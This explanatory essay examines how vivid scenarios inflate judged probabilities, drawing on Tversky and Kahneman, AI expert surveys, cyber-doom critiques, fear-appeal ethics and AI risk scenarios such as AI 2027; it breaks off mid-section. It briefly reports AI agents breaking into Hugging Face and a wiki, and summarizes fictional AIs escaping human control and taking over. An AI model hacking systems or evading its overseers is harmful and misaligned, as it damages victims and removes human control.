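In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professionals obey the rule, and they published the results in 1983. Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the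 two powers would completely suspend relations in the same year. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The second group's estimate for an invasion and a break in relations should have been no higher than the first group's estimate for a break alone, because any year with both is also a year with a break. It was more than three times as high, at 0.47% against 0.14%. (These are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating the average.) The forecasters made the same mistake about oil, giving a 0.22% chance of a 30% fall in American consumption but a 0.36% chance of that fall together with a dramatic price rise.

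One defence of the forecasters is that the longer question made some of them aware of a plausible route to a break in relations, through Poland, so they could reasonably raise their estimates. On this reading, the first group erred by overlooking Poland, and the experiment cannot show which estimate was closer to the truth.

People can judge a detailed scenario more probable than one of its parts even when they see both side by side. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank possible symptoms by probability in cases such as a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is typical of that condition and partial paralysis is very untypical. When a list contained both "partial paralysis" and the pair "shortness of breath and partial paralysis", most doctors ranked the pair as more probable, although a pair of symptoms can't be more probable than either symptom alone.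 Across five such problems, an average of 91% made this error. The doctors had not misread the question, since 60 of the 62 whom the researchers asked had understood that the patient might have other symptoms too.

Money made no difference in another test. Students chose a sequence of colours to bet on and would win $25 if it appeared somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, which cannot be more probable but looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

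The mistake is more common when one part of a description seems to cause another. In a problem about men in British Columbia, 58% of students thought it more probable that a man was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The proportion fell to 29% when the age described one man and the heart attack another, so that the age could not explain the heart attack. Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students judged it more probable that a smuggler under investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee, which would include killing him for revenge or in self-defence. Scenario writers have good literary reasons to give their criminals and machines motives, but each motive makes the scenario less probable by excluding other reasons for the same act.

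People made far fewer errors when they were asked for a count out of 100 people instead of a percentage, or when they were first asked about the second feature on its own.

| How the researchers asked about heart attacks and age | Students who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | 25% |
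| Number of men out of 100, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

An advocate can present the ransom-call scenario the same way. Out of 100 possible futures, software runs the calls in 50. A gang obtains the software in 25 of those and gathers its recordings in 12 or 13 of the 25. The banks then miss the payments in 6, and losses pass $1 billion in 3.

### Picturing an outcome and listing its causes

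Picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory did.

Imagining a scenario can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease said to be spreading on their campus. Students who imagined having easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Students who struggled to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had imagined nothing. A scenario whose mechanism is hard to picture may therefore make people less worried about the risk it describes.

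Listing several causes can have a similar effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). In standard probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions instead. "Death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to an accident", but the longer wording brings more examples to mind and generally draws a higher estimate. If s stands for how much support a description seems to have, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is:

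judged probability of H = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose a shopkeeper gives a support of 2 to "a voice-cloning gang will target this town next year" and 8 to "no gang will" (the numbers are made up). The shopkeeper then judges the chance of an attack to be 2/10, or 20%. A leaflet describes some gangs that target parents, some that target grandparents and some that target small businesses, and the support for an attack doubles to 4. The judged chance rises to 4/12, or 33%, though the leaflet has reported no new crime. Warnings rarely also list reasons no gang might come, such as arrests, stricter banks or richer targets elsewhere. If the leaflet had done so, the support for "no gang will" might have doubled too, returning the estimate to 20%.

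The formula is an approximation. It implies that the chances people give to an event and to its opposite always add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts' forecasts for about twenty years. In exercises described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts on Canada and Japan to consider broad futures for the country, then more specific scenarios within each. The futures excluded one another and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the probabilities the experts gave after the exercises added up to more than that.

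An expert might assign probabilities of 45%, 35%, 30% and 25% to four futures, exactly one of which will happen. These add up to 135%, so the expert ought to be willing to pay $1.35 for four tickets, one for each future, when only one ticket will pay out $1. Dividing each probability by the total makes them add up to 100% and lowers the 45% to 33%.

The scenario exercises misled open-minded experts the most. Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Foxes "consistently beat" hedgehogs at forecasting, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, but in the exercises they found more of the stories plausible and inflated their totals further. A scenario session meant to correct narrow thinking may therefore do the most harm to the judgment of participants who already think broadly.

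Intelligence agencies have tried to solve the problem with the analysis of competing hypotheses, a more formal procedure in which an analyst lists the rival explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* found that analysts who used the procedure were no more accurate than those who did not, and just as prone to unpacking effects. Correcting the estimates afterwards worked much better. The researchers cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then combining the answers of several analysts.

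### All tasks or all occupations

Forecasts about AI also depend heavily on wording. The best-known example comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

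An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a large task, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three published rounds it was more than sixty years later.

| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
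| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. The two sets of questions also differed in their instructions and in what respondents were asked beforehand. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. Support theory offers one possible explanation. Someone who has just pictured a job that is especially hard to automate has a vivid reason to think that full automation is far off, while the phrase "every task" brings no particular example to mind.

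Another change in wording had a large effect on answers to the question about tasks. Respondents who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for years that the researchers chose put the 50% point 34 years away.

A question about extinction in the same round, asked in several phrasings, comes even closer to the Istanbul test. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median answer was 5% when the question was whether future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 10% when the question named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so the second figure should not exceed the first. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, differ less but in the same direction. As in Istanbul,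 different people answered the two versions, and naming a cause again seems to have made the outcome more believable.

The answer format can matter far more. According to a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an earlier survey by the same institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but roughly one in 15 million (about 750,000 times lower) when they answered as one in some number and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Tiny probabilities are awkward to express in percentages, and the examples may have pulled answers towards their own odds, so neither figure cleanly measures what people believed.

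The dates in the table are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, although their forecasts were better than the public's. AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024 and said in its October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the results would come soon. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still used the 2023 round for its date of 2047.

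The newest comparable expert forecast, from June 2026, is for a different event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, with a median date of 2050. The institute's definition requires a system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition leaves out physical work, so the 2050 date cannot show whether the gap between tasks and occupations has closed.

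### What detail is good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought planners should keep using scenarios, which could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and set limits on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

Writing out the steps can expose an assumption that a general statement leaves unstated. "AI will make fraud much worse" does not mention banks, but the ransom-call scenario works only if banks let the payments through. If a day's delay on first-time transfers cut the chance of that step from 50% to 10%, the chance of the whole story would fall from about 3% to 0.6%. Dates and figures also let others check a scenario's accuracy later, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for *AI 2027* in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

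Scenarios can also correct overconfidence, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. A fraud analyst may be 90% sure that next year's losses from distress scams will fall between $4 million and $6 million. Writing one story in which gangs automate their calls and another in which phone companies block calls from faked numbers might convince the analyst that $20 million and $1 million are both possible. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, reported in 1993 that building scenarios led business students to widen their ranges. He argued that the method uses one bias to counter another, because a detailed story makes people take seriously a future they had dismissed.

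The same tendency produced Tetlock's inflated totals, so the benefit of writing scenarios depends on what people do afterward. A large forecasting tournament, in which volunteers predicted world events, trained some of them to imagine more possible futures and also taught them that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment. Other forecasters received training in probability instead, so the improvement was not unique to scenario training.

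### Twenty routes to the same harm

Critics of a scenario can also misuse the conjunction rule. In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. The win doesn't by itself show that the estimate was too low, since outcomes with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the stages were linked. A candidate who survives the first is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to survive the rest. With a 50% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at each later stage he reached, Trump's overall chance would have been about 16%.

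Even a correct multiplication gives the chance of one particular story, and the harm at its end may have many other causes. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 10%, and that it could come about in twenty mutually exclusive ways with a 0.5% chance each. An advocate publishes one of the twenty as a detailed scenario, and a critic proves that it cannot happen. The critic has removed 0.5 percentage points from the disaster and from the total of all possible futures, so the remaining risk is:

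9.5 ÷ 99.5 = 9.5%

The critic was right about the story, but that barely changes the risk. Refuting ten of the twenty routes would still leave a 5.3% risk, and getting it below 1% would require refuting nineteen. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that scenarios encourage this mistake, because a plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a better story than an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways.

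However, adding up the probabilities of twenty invented routes may overstate the risk, because support theory suggests that people tend to rate each route too highly when they judge it separately. Rating each route at 2% instead of 0.5% would raise the total from 10% to 40%. An advocate therefore needs to check the total against an independent overall estimate, such as one based on how often similar technologies have caused similar harm.

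The routes are not always as separate as the arithmetic assumes. If twelve of the twenty require software that can hold a convincing conversation with a frightened parent, showing that nobody can build such software would rule out all twelve and cut the risk from 10% to about 4%. A critic who has time to attack only one step should therefore choose the one that the most routes share.

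## Hypothetical catastrophes in cybersecurity debates

In most warnings about attacks on computer networks, hackers cut off the electricity, the phones or the banks, and society then falls apart. Sean Lawson, an American communication scholar, has been criticising that sequence since 2011 and calls the stories cyber-doom scenarios. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces their form to a television film about nuclear war.

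### From a film to an exercise and back

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about people in and around Kansas City during and after a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. About 100 million Americans watched it. President Ronald Reagan had seen it beforehand. Lawson writes that Reagan credited the film in his diary with helping to change his views on nuclear war, but the entry is more ambiguous. Reagan wrote that the film left him "greatly depressed", and he resolved both to keep a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. Straight after the broadcast, the journalist Ted Koppel chaired a live discussion between officials and scientists. In 2015 Koppel published *Lights Out*, a book warning that hackers could bring down the American power grid.

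In the early 1990s RAND, a research organisation with a long history of military war games, turned "the day after" into a planning method. Small teams play advisers to the president. They receive a briefing on a crisis set a few years ahead and must agree on advice within a limited time. A second briefing describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. The teams then return to the present and discuss which laws, spending or research would have given the president better choices. The players are mostly officials and executives, who can act on the conclusions at work.

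RAND ran one such exercise for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help it choose which security research to fund. In the scenario, published in 1996, a crisis in the Middle East led Iran to launch devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that by October 2026 Iran and the United States were at war, and that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. This counts against the scenario as a forecast but matters less for the exercise, because DARPA could have made sensible choices about research even if the imagined attacker turned out to be weak.

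CNN broadcast a later exercise, Cyber ShockWave, in February 2010. Former senior officials played a president's cabinet responding to a computer worm that spread between mobile phones and then disrupted essential services. They argued over whether the government had the legal power to cut off infected phones. Viewers made no decisions, so for them the programme was more like a film than an exercise. It gave the public and Congress, which was considering several cybersecurity bills, a disaster to picture.

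*American Blackout*, a National Geographic Channel docudrama from October 2013, depicts a ten-day national power cut through phone videos and mock news reports. An opening caption credits "previous events and expert opinions". Looting, rioting and deaths follow within three days. A family of "preppers", people who stockpile supplies for a disaster, hides in the mountains and draws guns on a neighbour who asks for food. They are in an armed standoff when a ringing phone reveals that the power is back.

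### Lawson's argument against cyber-doom

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson (2011) grants scenario writers' premise that a cyberattack alone could disrupt or destroy essential services on a large scale, then asks whether economic or social collapse would follow, as many of them assume. In a 2010 book, the former White House official Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described an attack that cripples every kind of American infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands. Others compared cyberattacks to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami or described them as a threat to "global civilization".

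These fears are older than computers. In the early twentieth century, Americans worried that criminals, whom they called "wire devils", could use the telegraph to crash the economy. Between the world wars, military theorists argued that industrial societies depended on so many linked systems that bombing would quickly bring panic and paralysis. Bombers destroyed more cities in the Second World War than in any other conflict, but the predicted collapse did not come. Studies by the American and British governments found little chaos. Within a day of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, staff from the city's twelve banks had gathered in one branch and begun making payments.

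Lawson concludes that if bombing, terrorism and Hurricane Katrina did not cause social collapse, their "cyber" equivalents probably would not either. After the Second World War, the US military feared that civilians might break down under atomic attack and paid researchers to study how people behave in disasters. The researchers repeatedly found that group panic is rare and that survivors usually start helping one another at once. On 11 September 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an evacuation largely organised by volunteers. When a two-day blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003, a sociologist in New York saw no panic or spike in crime, and residents were directing traffic at most junctions within minutes.

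This is strong evidence about panic but weaker evidence about harm. Lawson wrote that few if any deaths were attributed to the 2003 blackout, and cited one report of eleven. In 2012 the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone, most of them from disease. People can behave admirably in a blackout while others die because medical equipment or lifts have stopped. Most of Lawson's cases also involved damage in one region, with help arriving from outside, whereas a national power cut lasting weeks has no close precedent.

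Lawson thinks that talk of war and disaster pushes governments towards military and centralised responses, although most real incidents are crime, spying or protest. He cites a military operation that took down a jihadist web forum but also damaged unrelated computers and ruined an American intelligence operation. Senator Joseph Lieberman wanted the president to be able to disconnect the American internet from foreign traffic in a catastrophe, which Lawson compares to cities blacking themselves out in wartime. He would rather governments spent money on repair and maintenance, whose neglect he blames for the 2003 power blackout, and left local people and companies freer to respond.

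Invented disasters can affect policy. Lawson cites historical research showing that fear of German bombing, which airpower theorists had encouraged, weighed heavily in Britain's decision not to confront Hitler sooner. He has less evidence that cyber-doom stories produced the American policies he criticises. Real attacks on Estonia, Georgia and Google made headlines in the same years, and a 2008 breach of classified Pentagon networks was a major reason the military created Cyber Command.

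### What viewers tweeted

Lawson later looked for effects on an audience. He wrote *The Cyber-Doom Effect* with Sara Yeo and two other colleagues for the proceedings of the *8th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2016), held by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCD COE). The researchers collected 16,501 tweets with the hashtag #AmericanBlackout on the night of the first broadcast and for about twelve hours afterwards. They drew a random tenth and dropped one tweet that was not in English. Two people coded all 1,649 that remained and settled disagreements by discussion.

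| What the tweet expressed | Share of tweets |
|---|---|
| Such an attack was likely to affect the writer | 35.8% |
| The harm would be severe | 26.3% |
| Some response to the threat | 20.1% |
| Fatalism, or a wish not to think about it | 16.4% |
| Something the government could do to prevent it | 5.0% |
| Confidence in being able to cope | 0.9% |
| Something individuals could do to prevent it | 0% |

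About three-quarters of the fatalistic tweets treated an attack as likely to affect the writer, compared with 29% of the rest. Fatalism was even more strongly linked to seeing an attack as severe. Fear appeals are messages that stress a danger in order to change attitudes or behaviour, and the researchers concluded that extreme ones are counterproductive when they offer no effective response. Research on health campaigns supports this conclusion. *American Blackout* is an appeal of this kind, since the only private response it depicts is years of stockpiling that barely saves one family.

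The tweets are weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers had no comparison group and no record of what people thought before the film, so the fatalistic tweets may have come from viewers who were already fatalistic. About 70% of the tweets were reposts, and one gloomy joke reposted a hundred times counts as a hundred gloomy tweets. Reposts also violate the assumption of independent observations in the statistical test for the link.

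It is also hard to tell why few tweets mentioned the danger. The researchers suggest that viewers found it unbelievable, but someone who writes "this show is crazy" may believe every word. The tweets don't show whether anyone later bought water, changed a password or stopped listening to warnings. The researchers say the programme reached 86 million households, but that figure counts homes that received the channel. The actual audience was presumably far smaller, and those who tweeted were a small and talkative part of it.

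### Exercises and real attacks

Lawson would keep exercises. He quotes Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and he notes that political scientists are making war games more systematic. The Learjet exercise of 1998 exposed a gap in the rules for using force. Eligible Receiver, in 1997, went further, with National Security Agency staff posing as a hostile state and breaking into real Pentagon networks with freely available tools. The break-ins were a staged test of the defences, but an accompanying attack on the power grid was only simulated, so it could not show whether a real attack would have caused a blackout.

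Defenders also need practice with unfamiliar kinds of attack. In June 2024, American officials, AI companies and security firms held their first joint simulation of an attack on an important AI system. Participants told Axios that such an incident would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

The catastrophe scenarios have done much worse as forecasts. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who said he could "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people. The attacks that followed did serious damage, but for shorter periods and in fewer places than the scenarios described. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by switching equipment by hand. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia released in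 2017, spread through companies worldwide and cost an estimated $10 billion. In 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline itself as a precaution, and thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up. This panic buying counts against the claim that the public stays calm, though it ended soon after the fuel returned.

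Some real harm from cyberattacks has been less dramatic than the disasters in films. In 2024 a cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed results for weeks. One hospital trust later confirmed that a long wait for a test had contributed to a patient's death.

The absence of a national cyber catastrophe is good evidence against people who have predicted imminent disaster for decades, and poor evidence against those who think it a rare but serious risk. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% a year, the probability of thirty years without one would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 2% a year, the probability would have been 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the absence of one would be unsurprising.

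That record also comes mostly from human attackers, who are scarce and slow. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in hours, which would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to people quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Others said the company did not notice until after someone had notified the FBI. Futrelle reports that by mid-September OpenAI had also admitted that its agents had hacked a German wiki. In a staged test that month, the consulting firm Booz Allen found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 could compromise a realistic company network without human help, according to OODA Loop's *Companies Have 6 Months to Prepare for Automated Attacks*. These cases make a large AI-run attack more credible, but they are not evidence about Lawson's separate question of what the public would do afterwards.

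### The AI companies' "day after"

In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected something major within six to twelve months. The planners assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI, and focused mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". They knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. OpenAI said that its exercises covered a range of scenarios that were "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

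Lawson replied five days later that the scenario followed a familiar script in which disaster is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward, unless fear of the scenario makes it act first. He compared such exercises to the research that companies publish as marketing and identified members of Congress as the intended audience. He also blamed journalists for treating a scenario as evidence of a threat because serious people are worried about it.

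Curi's article gives that last complaint some support. Its words "catastrophic AI event" link to a February newsletter, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), whose lead item describes a hypothetical attack that shuts down hospitals and blacks out cities. A version of that item, Axios' *The Big One* (2026), says the material came from asking seven former officials and security experts what such an attack would look like. But Curi also cites a real theft of data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools.

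Other parts of Lawson's criticism apply less well here. The companies expected voters and politicians to be angry with them, which is more plausible than the looting in *American Blackout*, and preparing for that anger is ordinary corporate planning. The stronger objection is that a company that may cause a disaster, and writes its preferred law in advance, will tend to rehearse versions of the disaster in which that law looks sensible. Congress could reduce the problem by asking to see the scenarios and by having people outside the industry write some of their own.

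A month earlier, Lawson (2026) made a broader charge in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, arguing that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. Some distraction is plausible, since officials have limited time. But Richard Clarke was warning about both cyberattacks and al-Qaeda in those years, so concern about one did not always crowd out the other.

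The insiders' forecast will be partly testable by October 2027, when the twelve months end. But "major event" is vague enough that both sides could claim to have been right.

### Is it ethical to frighten people?

Even an accurate scenario can treat its audience badly. In *Cyber security fear appeals*, Karen Renaud and Marc Dupuis reviewed earlier research and found disagreement over whether fear appeals help at all. They then asked people on both sides of such messages what they thought of them. For *Scoping the ethical principles of cybersecurity fear appeals* (2020), they interviewed six researchers who design fear appeals and surveyed eleven company security chiefs and 400 American crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

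The researchers mostly approved of using fear. One thought lying would not be a terrible problem if the motive was to improve people's behaviour. Another had exaggerated a danger in a study and would not do it again, because participants were so angry. Among the security chiefs, four approved, six did not and one gave no opinion. The three with the most experience all approved, yet none of the eleven chiefs rated scary messages above 4 on a seven-point scale of effectiveness.

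After crowdworkers saw a frightening security message, about 44% approved of using fear this way, 47.5% did not, and the rest said it depended. When they could choose several words for how such messages made them feel, 43% picked "uneasy" and 41% "dislike". A third found the messages informative, but only 18.5% found them motivating and 5.5% empowering. These are opinions from small or unrepresentative samples. They also concern a warning to individuals, and viewers of a disaster film might answer differently.

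Dupuis and Renaud set the answers against three ethical traditions. A follower of Kant would object to frightening people as a means to someone else's end. A utilitarian would accept the fear if the benefits outweighed it, which requires evidence that the message works. A theorist of justice would ask whether the people targeted would consider it fair. From these ideas and the interviews they derived six principles:

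- get approval from an ethics board
- make the benefit to the audience clear
- use deception only with a strong justification
- recommend an action that people can actually take
- check for side effects while the message is in use
- debrief people afterwards.

The principles were written mainly for researchers, and the one on ethics boards does not apply to a television channel, but the others transfer fairly easily. *American Blackout* fails the one on recommended action, because by the time the story starts there is little a viewer could do. A company that briefs Congress on an AI catastrophe can recommend a law, but it should say how the law would benefit the company as well as the public. Several people objected to exaggeration as well as lies, so labeling a story as invented would not excuse making the danger look far more likely than its writers believe.

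Fear can also work against the security it is meant to improve. One security chief warned that it paralyses normal decision making. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) reported that in August 2026 many security leaders with bigger budgets for defence against AI attacks were frozen by decision fatigue, though the difficulty of the choices may explain this as well as fear does. Another chief told Dupuis and Renaud about a company that had circulated printed reports of employees' bad security habits. The reports dwindled to nothing, which looked like success, but employees resented the security department long after the company stopped printing them.

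## Scenarios and films about AI risk

Campaigners showed the film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017 at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had made it with the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. It lasts under eight minutes and, like *American Blackout*, uses mock news reports. In the film, the head of a fictional arms company demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill senators from one party and, later, politically active students. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says the film shows what would happen if technologies that already exist were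 combined. Millions of people watched it online.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, responded a month later in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He objected more to the plot than to the drone. The plot requires that governments mass-produce the drones as weapons against civilians, that nobody finds a good defence, that armies fail to keep the drones from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful. Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018 that swarms are dangerous because one person can launch thousands of drones without thousands of pilots. They also argued that a treaty would work mainly by stopping manufacturers from producing such weapons in bulk.

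The war in Ukraine has since tested parts of both positions, and the weapon in the film has come closer to reality than the story about terrorists. Both armies have built small explosive drones by the million, and in 2025 UN investigators concluded that Russian drone crews had deliberately attacked civilians in the Kherson region. But defenders have put up nets and jammers, and in the first years of the war human pilots steered nearly all the drones.

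### An acted family and some short stories

*The Social Dilemma* (2020), a Netflix film by Jeff Orlowski, mixes interviews with a fictional story. Former employees of Google, Facebook and Twitter explain how apps hold people's attention, while actors play a family whose teenage son drifts into an extremist political group. One actor plays three operators in a control room who decide what to put on the boy's phone. Orlowski wanted these scenes to make a hidden process visible. By Netflix's count, 38 million households watched the film in its first four weeks. The film won two Emmy Awards.

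Facebook complained in October 2020 that *The Social Dilemma* "buries the substance in sensationalism" and left out people who currently worked at the companies. The control room is the easiest part of the film to fault. Three men scheming about one boy represent software that ranks posts for billions of people by predicted engagement and has no plans for any of them. The film's defenders gained better evidence a year later, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. That harm is documented, but it is different from the slide into extremism that the actors portray.

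In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research charity, give their stories a smaller role. They divide the dangers into malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents in careless organisations, and AI systems that escape control. For each, they argue the case, add short invented stories and propose safeguards. They say that the bioterrorism story is hypothetical and that they kept it vague so that nobody could copy it. That was responsible, but it leaves out the step a sceptical reader would most want to check, so the story adds nothing to the argument.

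Researchers who study present harms, such as biased policing software, objected at the time that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from problems people already have. Hendrycks and colleagues replied, in a list of common questions, that society can work on both.

### How AI 2027 came about

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has drawn closer scrutiny than any other scenario about AI. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until its AI systems take over its research in 2027. One of those systems, Agent-4, speeds up the work fifty-fold, but the staff cannot tell whether it shares their aims, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain must either continue and risk losing control of the AI or stop and risk losing its lead. The scenario has two endings, a "race" ending in which the company continues and the AI eventually kills everyone,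 and a "slowdown" ending in which people keep control.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in 2021 that anticipated American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. For *AI 2027*, the team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each player takes a role and pursues its goals. The exercises make it harder for a writer to have a government or a company act stupidly to serve the plot. More than 100 people commented on the project, including dozens of experts on AI policy and dozens on the technology. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the result to make it more engaging.

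The team said its goal for the finished story was "predictive accuracy," but also called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go. Many readers were confused about what the date in the title meant, and the title reached many more people than the explanations of it did. In a note of November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance, were later. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster gives a development an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 28%. At the launch, Alexander had similarly suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat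 the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended the scenario as a way to notice important questions, but added that nobody has a crystal ball. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, found it worth reading both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that reflects the beliefs of people in and around the AI companies. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants companies to stop building superhuman AI, found only the race ending realistic and said that the slowdown ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles".

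### The curve behind the date

The most detailed criticism concerned the model the team had published to justify the date. A computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal read the code and wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version starts from METR's measurements of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can finish with a given reliability. In early 2025 the horizon was about 15 minutes at 80% reliability.

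The team gave roughly 40% probability to a steady exponential, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and another 40% to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings on the second curve is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 45 months.

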